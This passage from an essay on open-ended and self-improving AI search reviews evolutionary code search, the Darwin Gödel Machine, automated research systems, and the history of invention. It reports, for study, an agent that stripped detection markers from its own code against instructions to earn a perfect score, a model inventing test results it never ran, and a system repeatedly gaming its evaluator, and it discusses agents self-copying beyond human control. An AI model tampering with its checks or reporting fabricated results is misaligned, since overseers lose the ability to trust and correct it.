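Smith then tested the method's components in a preregistered experiment. He ran ten versions of the loop ten times each and compared them with independent attempts by the same model. The best of 15 independent attempts scored about 0.846 on average. The full scientific method scored only 0.803 and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Six of the other nine versions also failed to beat independent sampling. The best version, which scored 0.891, showed the model little more than the problem and its own last attempt.

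Even that lead came mostly from how the programs were tested. On separate data from 53 proteins, the best program from the full method scored 0.877, compared with 0.874 for the minimal loop and 0.876 for independent sampling. In one run, the loop kept raising a program's score on the practice data while its score on the separate data fell from 0.844 to 0.699.

Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what the model learned in training, and that evolutionary systems were right to rely on populations. His results are consistent with the first claim, although they come from one model and one task. The experiment can't support the claim about populations, because each loop developed one line of work at a time and none kept a population.

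### Evidence that variety helps

The best evidence is for mixing models from different developers. *DEI*, the study of programs that fight in a simulated computer memory, compares one model working alone, four copies of the same model, and four different models, all with the same total number of calls. The four searches exchange their best programs after each round.

| | Cells filled | QD-score |
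|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies filled no more of the archive than one model alone, so the mixed group's wider coverage seems to come from the differences between models. The QD-scores are less certain, because the identical copies lead according to a figure caption in the same paper. The mixed group's champions also won or tied more often against a fixed set of human-written opponents for all four models. For three of the four, though, the advantage over identical copies was smaller than the spread between runs. Variety clearly helped fill the archive here, but it is harder to say whether it helped find a better best program.

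The AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve papers also report tests that remove parts of each system. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem when the model edited the same initial program every time. This shows that building on earlier results helps, but Hill Sampling does that too. The ShinkaEvolve paper reports that, on the circle-packing problem, its mixed way of choosing parents beat both choosing at random and always editing the best program, and that rejecting near-copies saved effort. These results support keeping variety when samples are scarce. Hill Sampling later did slightly better on the same problem without these methods, but it used thousands of edits, compared with ShinkaEvolve's 150.

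### Crossing a valley in one step

One possible explanation for these results, which the experiments did not test, is that a language model makes changes large enough to skip the poor intermediate solutions that earlier searches needed an archive to get past. Large changes made at random are seldom useful.

A language model that has learned what good programs look like proposes edits that are biased toward them. Suppose one in a thousand of its proposals crosses the valley of worse programs between the current program and a better one. A hill climber that tries 512 edits per round then has a 40% chance of crossing in each round, and a more than 90% chance within five rounds. It never has to store the worse programs, because a single edit skips them.

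This would explain why choosing parents at random does so well, and why adding dissimilar programs to Hill Sampling didn't help. It may also explain why evolution gained more with Gemini 2.5 Flash, if that model less often wrote a good program on its first attempt. But if the model has only a tiny chance of proposing the right step, such as one in a billion, the advantage disappears and hill climbing gets stuck as before.

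One of the nine mathematical problems looks like such a case. It asks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and Hill Sampling, using models from three developers, all stopped at a score of 1.1095. AlphaEvolve had reached 1.1584, and later work has reached about 1.21. Beck and colleagues noticed that the program their search started from searched only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. When they removed that program, described the good sets to a different model and let each program run longer, the result rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

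ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve reached no higher than 1.1095, even with their archives of earlier programs. Independent sampling did slightly better, at 1.1237, perhaps because the model had no earlier program to imitate. An archive filled by one model from one starting point may contain many programs that share a mistaken assumption.

These studies don't refute the weak claim, but they reduce the range of problems it applies to, because a problem that traps random mutation may not trap a language model. None of the comparisons established beforehand that a problem was deceptive for the model's own edits. To test the claim with language models, researchers could collect problems where Hill Sampling has stalled on the same program for thousands of edits, then compare an archive, fresh starts and a second model from a different developer, giving each the same number of tokens. Since the problems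 would be chosen because Hill Sampling failed on them, the archive would have to beat the other two remedies to support the claim.

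## Systems that search for better versions of themselves

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the programs improve but most of the search procedure stays the same. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its prompts, and EvoX evolves its rule for choosing parents, but the evolved programs don't write new ones in either system. If the candidates are programs that edit code, a better candidate is also better at generating new candidates, so each improvement may make the next one easier to find.

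Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is an extreme version, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this about a realistic system. Giving a coding program a tool for running tests sounds useful, for example, but it may lead the language model that uses it to make more mistakes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a trial, in which the program changes its code and then tests the result.

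The candidates in the search are *coding agents*. Each consists of a language model and the code around it, which contains the prompts and tools and sets the order of work. Only this code changes, while the model stays frozen. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

### One self-modification at a time

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects, the search repeats these steps:

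1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give the logs of one of the parent's failed tasks to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software developer.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the strongest agents a further 140.
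5. Store every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of $0.5\times 0.1=0.05$. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to branch from it.

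The rule, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Go-Explore, never compares what two agents do, so the designer doesn't have to choose a behaviour descriptor. But an agent with no children gets the full bonus even if it is nearly a copy of another agent, which makes the search less divergent than novelty search.

### What the archive and the self-editing added

After producing 80 new agents, the search had raised the best score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the best score rose from 14% to 38%. One important change was an editing tool that replaces a single piece of text, so the agent no longer had to rewrite the whole file. Other changes had agents try a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

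Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Has the original agent make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Has no archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row compares the full system with a weak baseline, so the large gap is weaker evidence for the archive than it looks. The baseline keeps its latest working agent even when that agent is worse than its parent, so one bad change handicaps everything after it. A hill climber would have rejected the change. The second row is a fairer test of divergence. In that row, the greedy version made about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks.

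The third row tests self-improvement with a version that has the same archive and the same rule for choosing parents, but an editor that never gets better. This version improved early and then slowed down. The comparison suggests that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving agents, which is the assumption behind the whole design.

Each figure in the table is a single score. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats for the other versions. Polyglot scores during the search come from 50 tasks, so the full system leads the greedy version by 19 tasks to 15. If the greedy version varies as little between runs as the full one, this lead is probably not just luck. The scores are still somewhat inflated, because the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky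 one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the winning agent solved 30.7%, down from 38% on the 50 tasks, while the original agent's score hardly changed.

The versions also differed in cost. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either the version without an archive or the one with a fixed editor. One likely reason is that more of the full system's agents got past the first ten tasks to the longer tests. About 51% of its agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the cheaper versions. The weak claim is about searches with equal budgets, but these runs were equal only in the number of agents.

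Some of the improvements worked with other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot had used o3-mini for the test tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it solved 36.8%, barely more than the original agent's 35.6%.

SWE-bench Verified is now trusted much less. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. These faults weaken the claim that an agent solves half of all such problems more than they weaken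 the comparison between versions, because the versions used the same model and drew on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues had thought it likely that models had trained on SWE-bench, which is one reason they also used Polyglot. The four versions finished in the same order on that benchmark.

When o1 proposed improvements, it saw the benchmark's hidden tests and could have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that it had.

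### Successors that change the search itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left these fixed to save money, and warned that evolving them as well could take exponentially more computation.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges how promising a parent is by a measure of its whole *clade*, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. An agent that scores well on coding tasks may still have weaker descendants than a mediocre one. The clade measure is close to the potential that Kistemaker and Whiteson wanted descriptors to capture but couldn't calculate in advance, though it offers an estimate only for agents that already have descendants.

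Other successors change the improvement step. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, without waiting for a new generation. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience, whereas agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherit only from a single parent. Hyperagents, a 2026 system from another group led by Zhang, goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and has improved performance in more than one domain.

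Such a system comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea, but it can also damage the procedure that produces its improvements. If a change to the procedure raises the next few scores by making edits more cautious, it may not become clear until much later that the search has stopped discovering anything. The archive therefore needs to hold older procedures as well as older agents.

### Research ideas that grow from earlier ones

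AI systems could also improve themselves indirectly, by doing research on machine learning. The AI Scientist does such research but doesn't yet apply the results to itself. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Shengran Hu, who worked on both the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes having it do so as one of the most exciting directions for the work.

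In the system described by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a language model proposes ideas that vary or extend those in an archive. For each idea it writes a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments, and in one version it also rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches the scientific literature and discards ideas too close to published work. It then writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper.

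A later version runs the experiments as a branching search in four stages, from a first prototype to tests that remove one component at a time. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising branch and the system drops the others. The search is therefore fairly divergent when it generates ideas and convergent when it tests them. A surprising side result that doesn't help the current paper is unlikely to be followed up, although in human research such a result sometimes becomes the next project.

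In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the AI-generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were assessing came from an AI system, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. Lu and colleagues withdrew the high-scoring paper, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

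The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising output at each stage, so one success in three overstates what the system does by itself. Common faults included naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that didn't implement the idea properly and inaccurate citations.

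In their 2024 paper on the first version, the developers acknowledged that it often came up with very similar ideas in different runs, even with different language models. The 2026 paper describes the ideas as diverse, but its main measure is an automated reviewer that scores papers one at a time. This reviewer agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, and it gives higher scores to papers written with newer models, but it can't detect whether papers repeat one another. The literature check doesn't fully solve this either, because it compares ideas with published work, and most of the system's own earlier ideas are unpublished.

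The vision-language models in the rebuilt Picbreeder behaved similarly, filling their archives with foxes and fishbones. In both cases an archive supplied earlier finds to build on, but the model that built on them was itself strongly biased toward certain kinds of results.

### From research groups to a company

Several researchers in this field have since founded a company, Recursive, to pursue self-improving AI. They include Jeff Clune, who helped create MAP-Elites and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led research on open-endedness at Google DeepMind. The company launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding and no published technical results. Its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, claimed that the fastest route to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms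 that drive endless innovation".

The first ones came in June, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. The company reported new records from its automated research system on three benchmarks:

- In NanoChat Autoresearch, the task is to train the best small language model possible on a small computing budget. Recursive lowered the error on unseen text from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte, and says its method reaches the old error 1.3 times faster.
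- In the NanoGPT Speedrun, the task is to train a small model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. The time fell from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- SOL-ExecBench asks for faster versions of the small programs that run on graphics processors.

Records like these are useful evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that a public contest like the speedrun lets people compare agents' contributions with human researchers' progress over time. Improving a record that people have already worked hard on is also more impressive than beating a weak baseline.

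But they test only a small part of what Recursive claimed at its launch. The company chose these tasks because they have clear scores and little random variation, which makes them good examples of search toward a fixed target. A faster training run doesn't show whether the system found it by keeping diverse intermediate results or by improving the best program step by step, as Hill Sampling does. The scores also don't show whether the system got better at research over time. In the talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026), Recursive's own chief executive, Richard Socher, distinguishes truly self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on tasks like NanoChat.

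Socher describes the results more boldly in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), where he says that the system can outperform years of human optimisation and that its advantage will compound. The speedrun record, set by a margin of 2.2 seconds, supports the first claim. To support the second, Recursive would have to show that a version of the system improved by its own research needs less computing to make its next discoveries than the original would have needed.

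### When the candidate can edit the evidence

A search with a flawed evaluator tends to find the flaw, as AdaEvolve did when it scheduled one transaction and skipped 99. A self-modifying agent can go further and change the records that the evaluator relies on, as in a case that Zhang and colleagues describe.

The researchers had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its prompt became very long, sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. In one example it reported, with timings, that six tests had passed. They gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of stopping this. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code added special markers to the record. If those markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points from a maximum score of 2.

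In a search of 150 rounds, Agent 96 scored 1.67 by honest means, after its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, including deleting invented results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from its own code, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could still invent results but the detector could no longer find them.

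Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it didn't prevent the cheating, because the detector depended on records that the agent's own code produced. It would have been safer to have a separate program, which the agents couldn't edit, write the records. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate the rest and halt it.

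The archive had some value as a safeguard here. It kept both the honest agent and the top scorer, along with the changes that led to each, so people could read how the perfect score came about. A search that kept only its top scorer would have discarded the honest agent. In the main experiments, the system also ran isolated from the host computer, with time limits, and could change only its own Python code. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour.

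Recursive seems to have met the same problem. According to the newsletter Loop Daily (2026), the company admitted that its system kept trying to game its evaluator, so strengthening the evaluator became part of the research loop. That is sensible when the goal is a training time measured in seconds, but loopholes are much harder to define for a less precise goal, such as producing interesting research.

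### Creativity and control

These cases all involve a fixed score. A search without one raises a different problem, because its designers don't know what it will produce. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone can control the creativity of such a system productively and predictably, and proposed that artificial life researchers study the question. A tight constraint may exclude the stepping stones that make the search worthwhile, while a loose one may allow something harmful.

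The minimal criterion in novelty search is a small example of this tension. A rule that a maze robot must stop inside the maze's original boundary is easy to write because its author knows roughly what the robot can do. If the search could also invent new bodies and new mazes, the author would have to keep rewriting the rule without knowing what the search would invent next.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), a position paper by Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues, argues that guidance suited to an early stage of an open-ended system may stop working later, so people have to keep updating it. It also argues that aligning such a system with human values is a distinct problem. The usual approach assumes that designers write down an objective and then check that the system pursues what they meant. An open-ended system has no fixed objective to check, and unsafe behaviour may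 come from the interaction of several agents, models and tools that are each safe alone.

That difference is smaller in today's systems than the argument suggests. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Recursive's system both have explicit scores, and the failures that researchers have documented are ordinary cases of exploiting a score. There is much less experimental evidence about what goes wrong in a search without one.

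Hughes and colleagues expect the danger to grow when an open-ended system can act on the world as well as create things. They suggest borrowing safeguards from reinforcement learning, such as penalties for side effects and safe exploration, which keeps an agent away from dangerous actions while it learns. Both require someone to recognise dangers or unwanted effects in advance, which is harder when the system's purpose is to do what nobody has seen before.

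*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, takes the comparison with biological evolution further and distinguishes two ways in which AI systems could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from the surroundings, and whatever copies itself most successfully spreads. According to their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolution tends to produce selfish actors, which could break a system's alignment with human goals. This doesn't require superior intelligence, since even a virus can spread without any.

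Critics doubt that the second scenario is close. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. But it rejects the conclusion that AI is about to escape domestication.

The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to the breeder scenario. Its agents reproduce only when a program written by people selects them, so anyone who stops that program ends the line. Agent 114 shows that breeding still has risks, because selecting on a faulty measure favours agents that exploit the fault. But people could inspect that agent and decline to use it. They would lose this option if agents could copy themselves to other computers and obtain the money or processing power to keep running. Selection would then favour whatever helped the agents spread, and improving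 a benchmark would no longer change which ones survived. It is therefore more useful to watch whether people keep control of copying than how intelligent the agents are.

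## Whether evolution, technology and science discovered this way

Selection with nobody in charge is also one of the main examples supporting the middle claim, that people and algorithms seldom reach ambitious discoveries by aiming at them. In his lecture slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley groups natural evolution, technology and culture with the picture-breeding website. He argues that all four innovate because they preserve diverse stepping stones, and that these aren't preserved for what they might lead to.

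### Inventions whose parts came from elsewhere

Most of the examples in Stanley and Lehman's book come from technology. Magnetrons were already powering radar sets when Percy Spencer noticed, in 1946, that one had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket, which led to the microwave oven. Engines existed before anyone put one in an aeroplane, and vacuum tubes before anyone built a computer with them. They hypothesize from cases like these that "almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind".

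The dates support the book's account of the vacuum tube. John Ambrose Fleming patented an early one in 1904 as a detector of radio signals, and engineers later used tubes to amplify telephone calls and broadcasts. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, contained about 18,000 of them. The book also says the first computer was built with vacuum tubes, but that depends on what counts as a computer. Konrad Zuse's Z3 ran in 1941 using telephone relays, which were much slower than tubes, and Charles Babbage had designed a mechanical computer a century earlier.

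Babbage, Zuse and the builders of ENIAC were all trying to make a calculating machine, so the computer is a poor example of a discovery that nobody was looking for. The microwave oven is a better one. The vacuum tube, however, was a part invented for another purpose. Most of the historical argument is about where parts come from, while the middle claim is about whether aiming at the whole invention works. An inventor can aim at a goal and still use parts that other people made for other reasons.

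How many parts came from elsewhere also depends on how narrowly each part is defined. Engines were first developed for other uses, but the Wright brothers' mechanic built the light engine that flew in 1903 for their aeroplane, and the brothers had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they made for the purpose. The engine therefore supports the hypothesis if the prerequisite is listed as "the engine", but counts against it if the prerequisite is "an engine light enough to fly". Stanley and Lehman chose their examples to illustrate the point, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is.

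### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman gave a more general account of how one new thing leads to another. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) explains his idea of the *adjacent possible* as everything that can be reached in one step by changing or recombining what already exists. Each such step expands the adjacent possible, because the new thing can itself be changed or recombined. The paper gives video sharing as an example of an idea that was outside the adjacent possible when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. In these terms, a stepping stone is a discovery that brings something else within one step.

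Tria and colleagues turned this into a model with an urn full of coloured balls. Each colour is a possible word, song or invention, and the sequence of draws is the history that actually happens. The urn starts with $N_0$ balls, all of different colours, and each draw follows three rules:

1. Take out a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back with $\rho$ more balls of the same colour.
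3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add $\nu+1$ balls in colours that are new to the urn.

The second rule makes familiar things more likely to recur, and the third makes each novelty open up others. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, with $\rho=2$ and $\nu=1$:

| Draw | Colour | Urn afterwards | Chance that the next colour is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 in 2 |
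| 1 | Red (new) | 3 red, 1 each of blue, green and yellow | 3 in 6 |
| 2 | Red | 5 red, 1 each of blue, green and yellow | 3 in 8 |
| 3 | Green (new) | 5 red, 3 green, 1 each of blue, yellow, white and black | 4 in 12 |

After three draws there are four untried colours, twice as many as at the start, yet the chance of drawing one has fallen to a third. The possibilities keep growing, but familiar balls pile up faster. If $D$ is the number of different colours drawn after $t$ draws, new ones appear at the rate

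$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\frac{N_0+\nu D}{N_0+(\nu+1)D+\rho t}.$$

When $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the term $\rho t$ eventually dominates the bottom line. The rate is then close to $\nu D/\rho t$, which gives

$$D\propto t^{\,\nu/\rho}.$$

In the example, $D$ grows like the square root of $t$, so in the long run a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, new colours keep appearing at a steady rate.

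Real sequences follow the same kind of curve, known as Heaps' law. Tria and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.45 for new words in books, 0.56 for artists and 0.68 for songs on the music site Last.fm, 0.77 for the Wikipedia pages that contributors edit, and 0.78 for tags on web bookmarks. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a suitable choice of $\nu$ and $\rho$ gives any exponent below 1. Tria and colleagues also note that drawing at random from a fixed list produces the law, provided that some items are much more common than others in the right proportions. The curves do count against an older urn model, devised for genetic mutations, in which one novelty does not make another more likely. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes this model, in which the number of colours grows only logarithmically.

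The better evidence is that related novelties come in bursts. Someone who discovers a singer tends to play several of that singer's songs soon afterwards. When Tria and colleagues shuffled the order of events, the bursts were much weaker. A second version of the urn model, in which balls unrelated to the last one drawn are less likely to be drawn next, reproduces this pattern.

None of this shows whether people aimed at what they found. The model draws balls at random, but the record would contain bursts whether a listener set out to hear everything by one band or drifted from song to song. The songs were also new only to the listener, since somebody else had already written them. Kauffman praised the model but objected that each new colour comes from a single earlier one, whereas new goods often combine several old ones.

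Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, tested the idea on the new products of Swedish engineering firms from 1908 to 2016. New types of product made up a shrinking share of each organisation's innovations, as Heaps' law predicts. The rate of innovation rose in proportion to the number of innovations an organisation had already made. It would have risen faster if firms could explore every possible combination of what they knew.

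Taalbi's other result bears more directly on the middle claim, which rests partly on the argument that nobody can tell in advance which finds will be stepping stones. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, similarly argues that what exists in the living world limits what can come next, but that nobody can state the next step beforehand. Taalbi found that the pattern of which products organisations develop together helped predict where they would diversify later. The adjacent possible is therefore partly predictable for firms looking one step ahead. Nobody can say how much of it the firms missed, because possibilities that nobody takes up leave no record. Predicting a firm's next product line is also far easier than predicting in 1904 that radio detectors would matter to computing.

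### Two centuries of patents

Patents record combinations of technologies as well as new technologies. The US Patent Office labels each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, from a list of about 161,000. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) counted these codes on patents granted between 1790 and 2010.

- Some 77% of patents carried at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but the share has since fallen to about 12%.
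- About 60% of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. The other 40% reused an existing combination. This ratio held for almost the entire period.
- New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while patents and new combinations kept growing together.

Inventors therefore work mostly with existing parts, consistent with the historical argument, but they don't combine them at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that if inventors picked at random from all possible combinations of 10,000 codes, the chance of picking the same combination twice would be about one in 10,000. Inventors also tend to combine related technologies. About half of recent patents with several codes draw them all from one broad class of technology, compared with about 30% in the decades after the Second World War.

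The patent data also differ from the urn model. In the simplest case ($\nu$ no larger than $\rho$), a colour first drawn at step 10 is eventually drawn about ten times as often as one first drawn at step 100, because it has had longer to multiply. Youn and colleagues found hardly any such advantage for older technologies. Some codes were used far more than others, but their age didn't explain the difference, so usefulness or fashion presumably matters more.

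These counts don't record why somebody made each part, which is the information the middle claim needs most. An inventor who needed a lighter engine and built one, and an inventor who found a use for a leftover radar component, would both show up as a combination of codes. The patents themselves could supply this information, because their claims state an invention's purpose. Somebody could take a list of major inventions, trace the patents for their components, and count how many mention the later invention or anything like it. That would test Stanley and Lehman's hypothesis about prerequisites on a sample they hadn't picked, although patents leave out failed projects and much of science.

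### How scientists choose their questions

For science, the closest thing to such a record is a network of chemicals that Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) built in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* from about 6.5 million summaries of biomedical articles. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. Each later article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or add a chemical new to the network.

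From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though untried links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 at the start and 188 to 1 at the end. Many untried links must be worthless, since most chemicals are unrelated, but Foster and colleagues think scientists were also passing up real opportunities.

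Articles that took more risk did better on average, if they appeared at all. Those that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. For a scientist who cares only about citations, a new link is worth trying if

$$p_{\text{new}}\times 11.00 \;\ge\; p_{\text{repeat}}\times 8.38,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the project leads to a publication. If 80% of the safe projects succeed, at least 61% of those that look for a new link would have to, and at least 52% of those that look for a new chemical. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, though they can't check, because failed projects rarely leave an article behind. They suggest that scientists take the risk for a chance at exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes did publish more of the unusual links than other scientists,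 but this too leaves out everyone who gambled and lost.

The study measures how unusual a result was, and a scientist can reach an unusual result by aiming at it. These figures therefore don't by themselves support searching without an objective, although Stanley and Lehman do want science to collect stepping stones. A chemist may introduce a new chemical while designing a drug for a particular disease, or may only repeat known links while drifting from topic to topic. Foster and colleagues' examples of scientists who took risks are Frederick Sanger, who worked out a method for reading DNA, and Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem known since the seventeenth century.

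Wiles's proof also shows how the two views can both be partly right. It uses elliptic curves and modular forms, stepping stones that mathematicians had studied for other reasons. Their link to Fermat's equation became clear only in the 1980s. Wiles then started work in earnest, and the last long stretch was aimed directly at proving the theorem.

Scientists as a group might discover more by taking more risks. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated a field as a network of links that experiments gradually uncover, and compared scientists' choices with simulated alternatives. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), real fields grew more cautious with age and concentrated on well-known, central molecules. The most efficient of the thousands of simulated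 strategies instead looked for more distant connections as a field matured.

Evans told Inside Science that he would have expected scientists to move to riskier experiments as the returns on safe ones fell, which makes sense if nearby links run out. A later analysis, *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, found that discoveries built up faster when the facts they joined were already close in the citation network, which suggests that habit and familiarity influence the order of discovery.

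In the simulations, publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery. A published failure works like an entry in a novelty search archive, because it lets others see what has already been tried. This is probably the most practical support for divergent search in these studies. However, the simulated scientists were uncovering a network drawn from published research, so the simulations could measure how quickly a strategy uncovered that network, but not whether it would have led to a kind of finding that nobody has made yet.

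### Evolution has no goal, but it does have selection

Biological evolution fits the middle claim best in one respect, because nobody set it a target. It produced poets from flatworms without aiming to. Stanley and Lehman add that the flatworm's one great achievement was bilateral symmetry, which nobody looking for the ancestors of poets would have thought to reward.

Evolution does have something like an objective at each step, however. An organism's genes spread if it survives and reproduces better than its rivals in the same surroundings. This works like a local, changing score, and it doesn't reward difference for its own sake. A mutant gains from being unusual only if it can live somewhere or on something that others don't compete for. Evolution is therefore closer to algorithms in which each candidate competes only with its neighbours, or to novelty search with a minimal criterion,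 than to plain novelty search. It also has no archive, so extinct species don't come back as parents, although old forms such as bacteria persist because their way of life still works.

Biologists also disagree about how much of life's variety selection produced. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most genetic changes that spread through a species do so by chance, because they make no difference to survival. He never claimed that chance could account for something as intricate as an eye, though others raise this as an objection. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized their colleagues for being too quick to explain every trait as an adaptation. In comparing inventions with organisms, Youn and colleagues cite work that found that selection guided evolution's exploration of possible body forms.

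This dispute affects what kind of search we take evolution to be. If selection explains most of what evolved, evolution looks like many small convergent searches whose targets keep moving, but if drift and accidents of history supplied much of the variety, it looks more like a process that wanders and keeps whatever is good enough. Stanley and Lehman favour a third account, in which life had to become more complex once the simple ways of living were taken. Gould thought a trend toward complexity needed no such pressure, because life began about as simple as it could be and random change could only spread toward greater complexity.

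The evolution of feathers fits either view. Fossils show feathers on dinosaurs that couldn't fly, so they probably kept the animals warm or attracted mates long before they helped any animal fly. Selection for those earlier uses produced a stepping stone to flight before there was any selection for flight. This strongly supports the idea that stepping stones needn't resemble what they lead to.

Evolution is much weaker support for the idea that aiming at a goal gets in the way, because evolution has never had a goal. Stanley and Lehman say that you couldn't evolve intelligence in a Petri dish by measuring intelligence. They are surely right, but probably because every microbe in the dish would score about zero. That would give the search no direction, which is a different problem from deception. Evolution also took billions of years to produce its results, and we have been able to study them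 on only one planet.

### Programmes that aimed and succeeded

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing are the obvious objections to the middle claim. The United States began a full-scale effort to build the bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. In May 1961, when the country's only human spaceflight had lasted 15 minutes, President Kennedy asked for a landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. Two astronauts landed in July 1969. Both projects were ambitious, and both had a specific target, a deadline and a great deal of money.

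Stanley and Lehman reply that setting an objective makes sense when it is only one stepping stone away. Much of the history of the bomb supports them. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium nuclei could split in December 1938, in an experiment that had nothing to do with weapons. A government that set out to build an atomic bomb in 1900 would not have known to pay for experiments with uranium and neutrons, because nobody had discovered the neutron yet.

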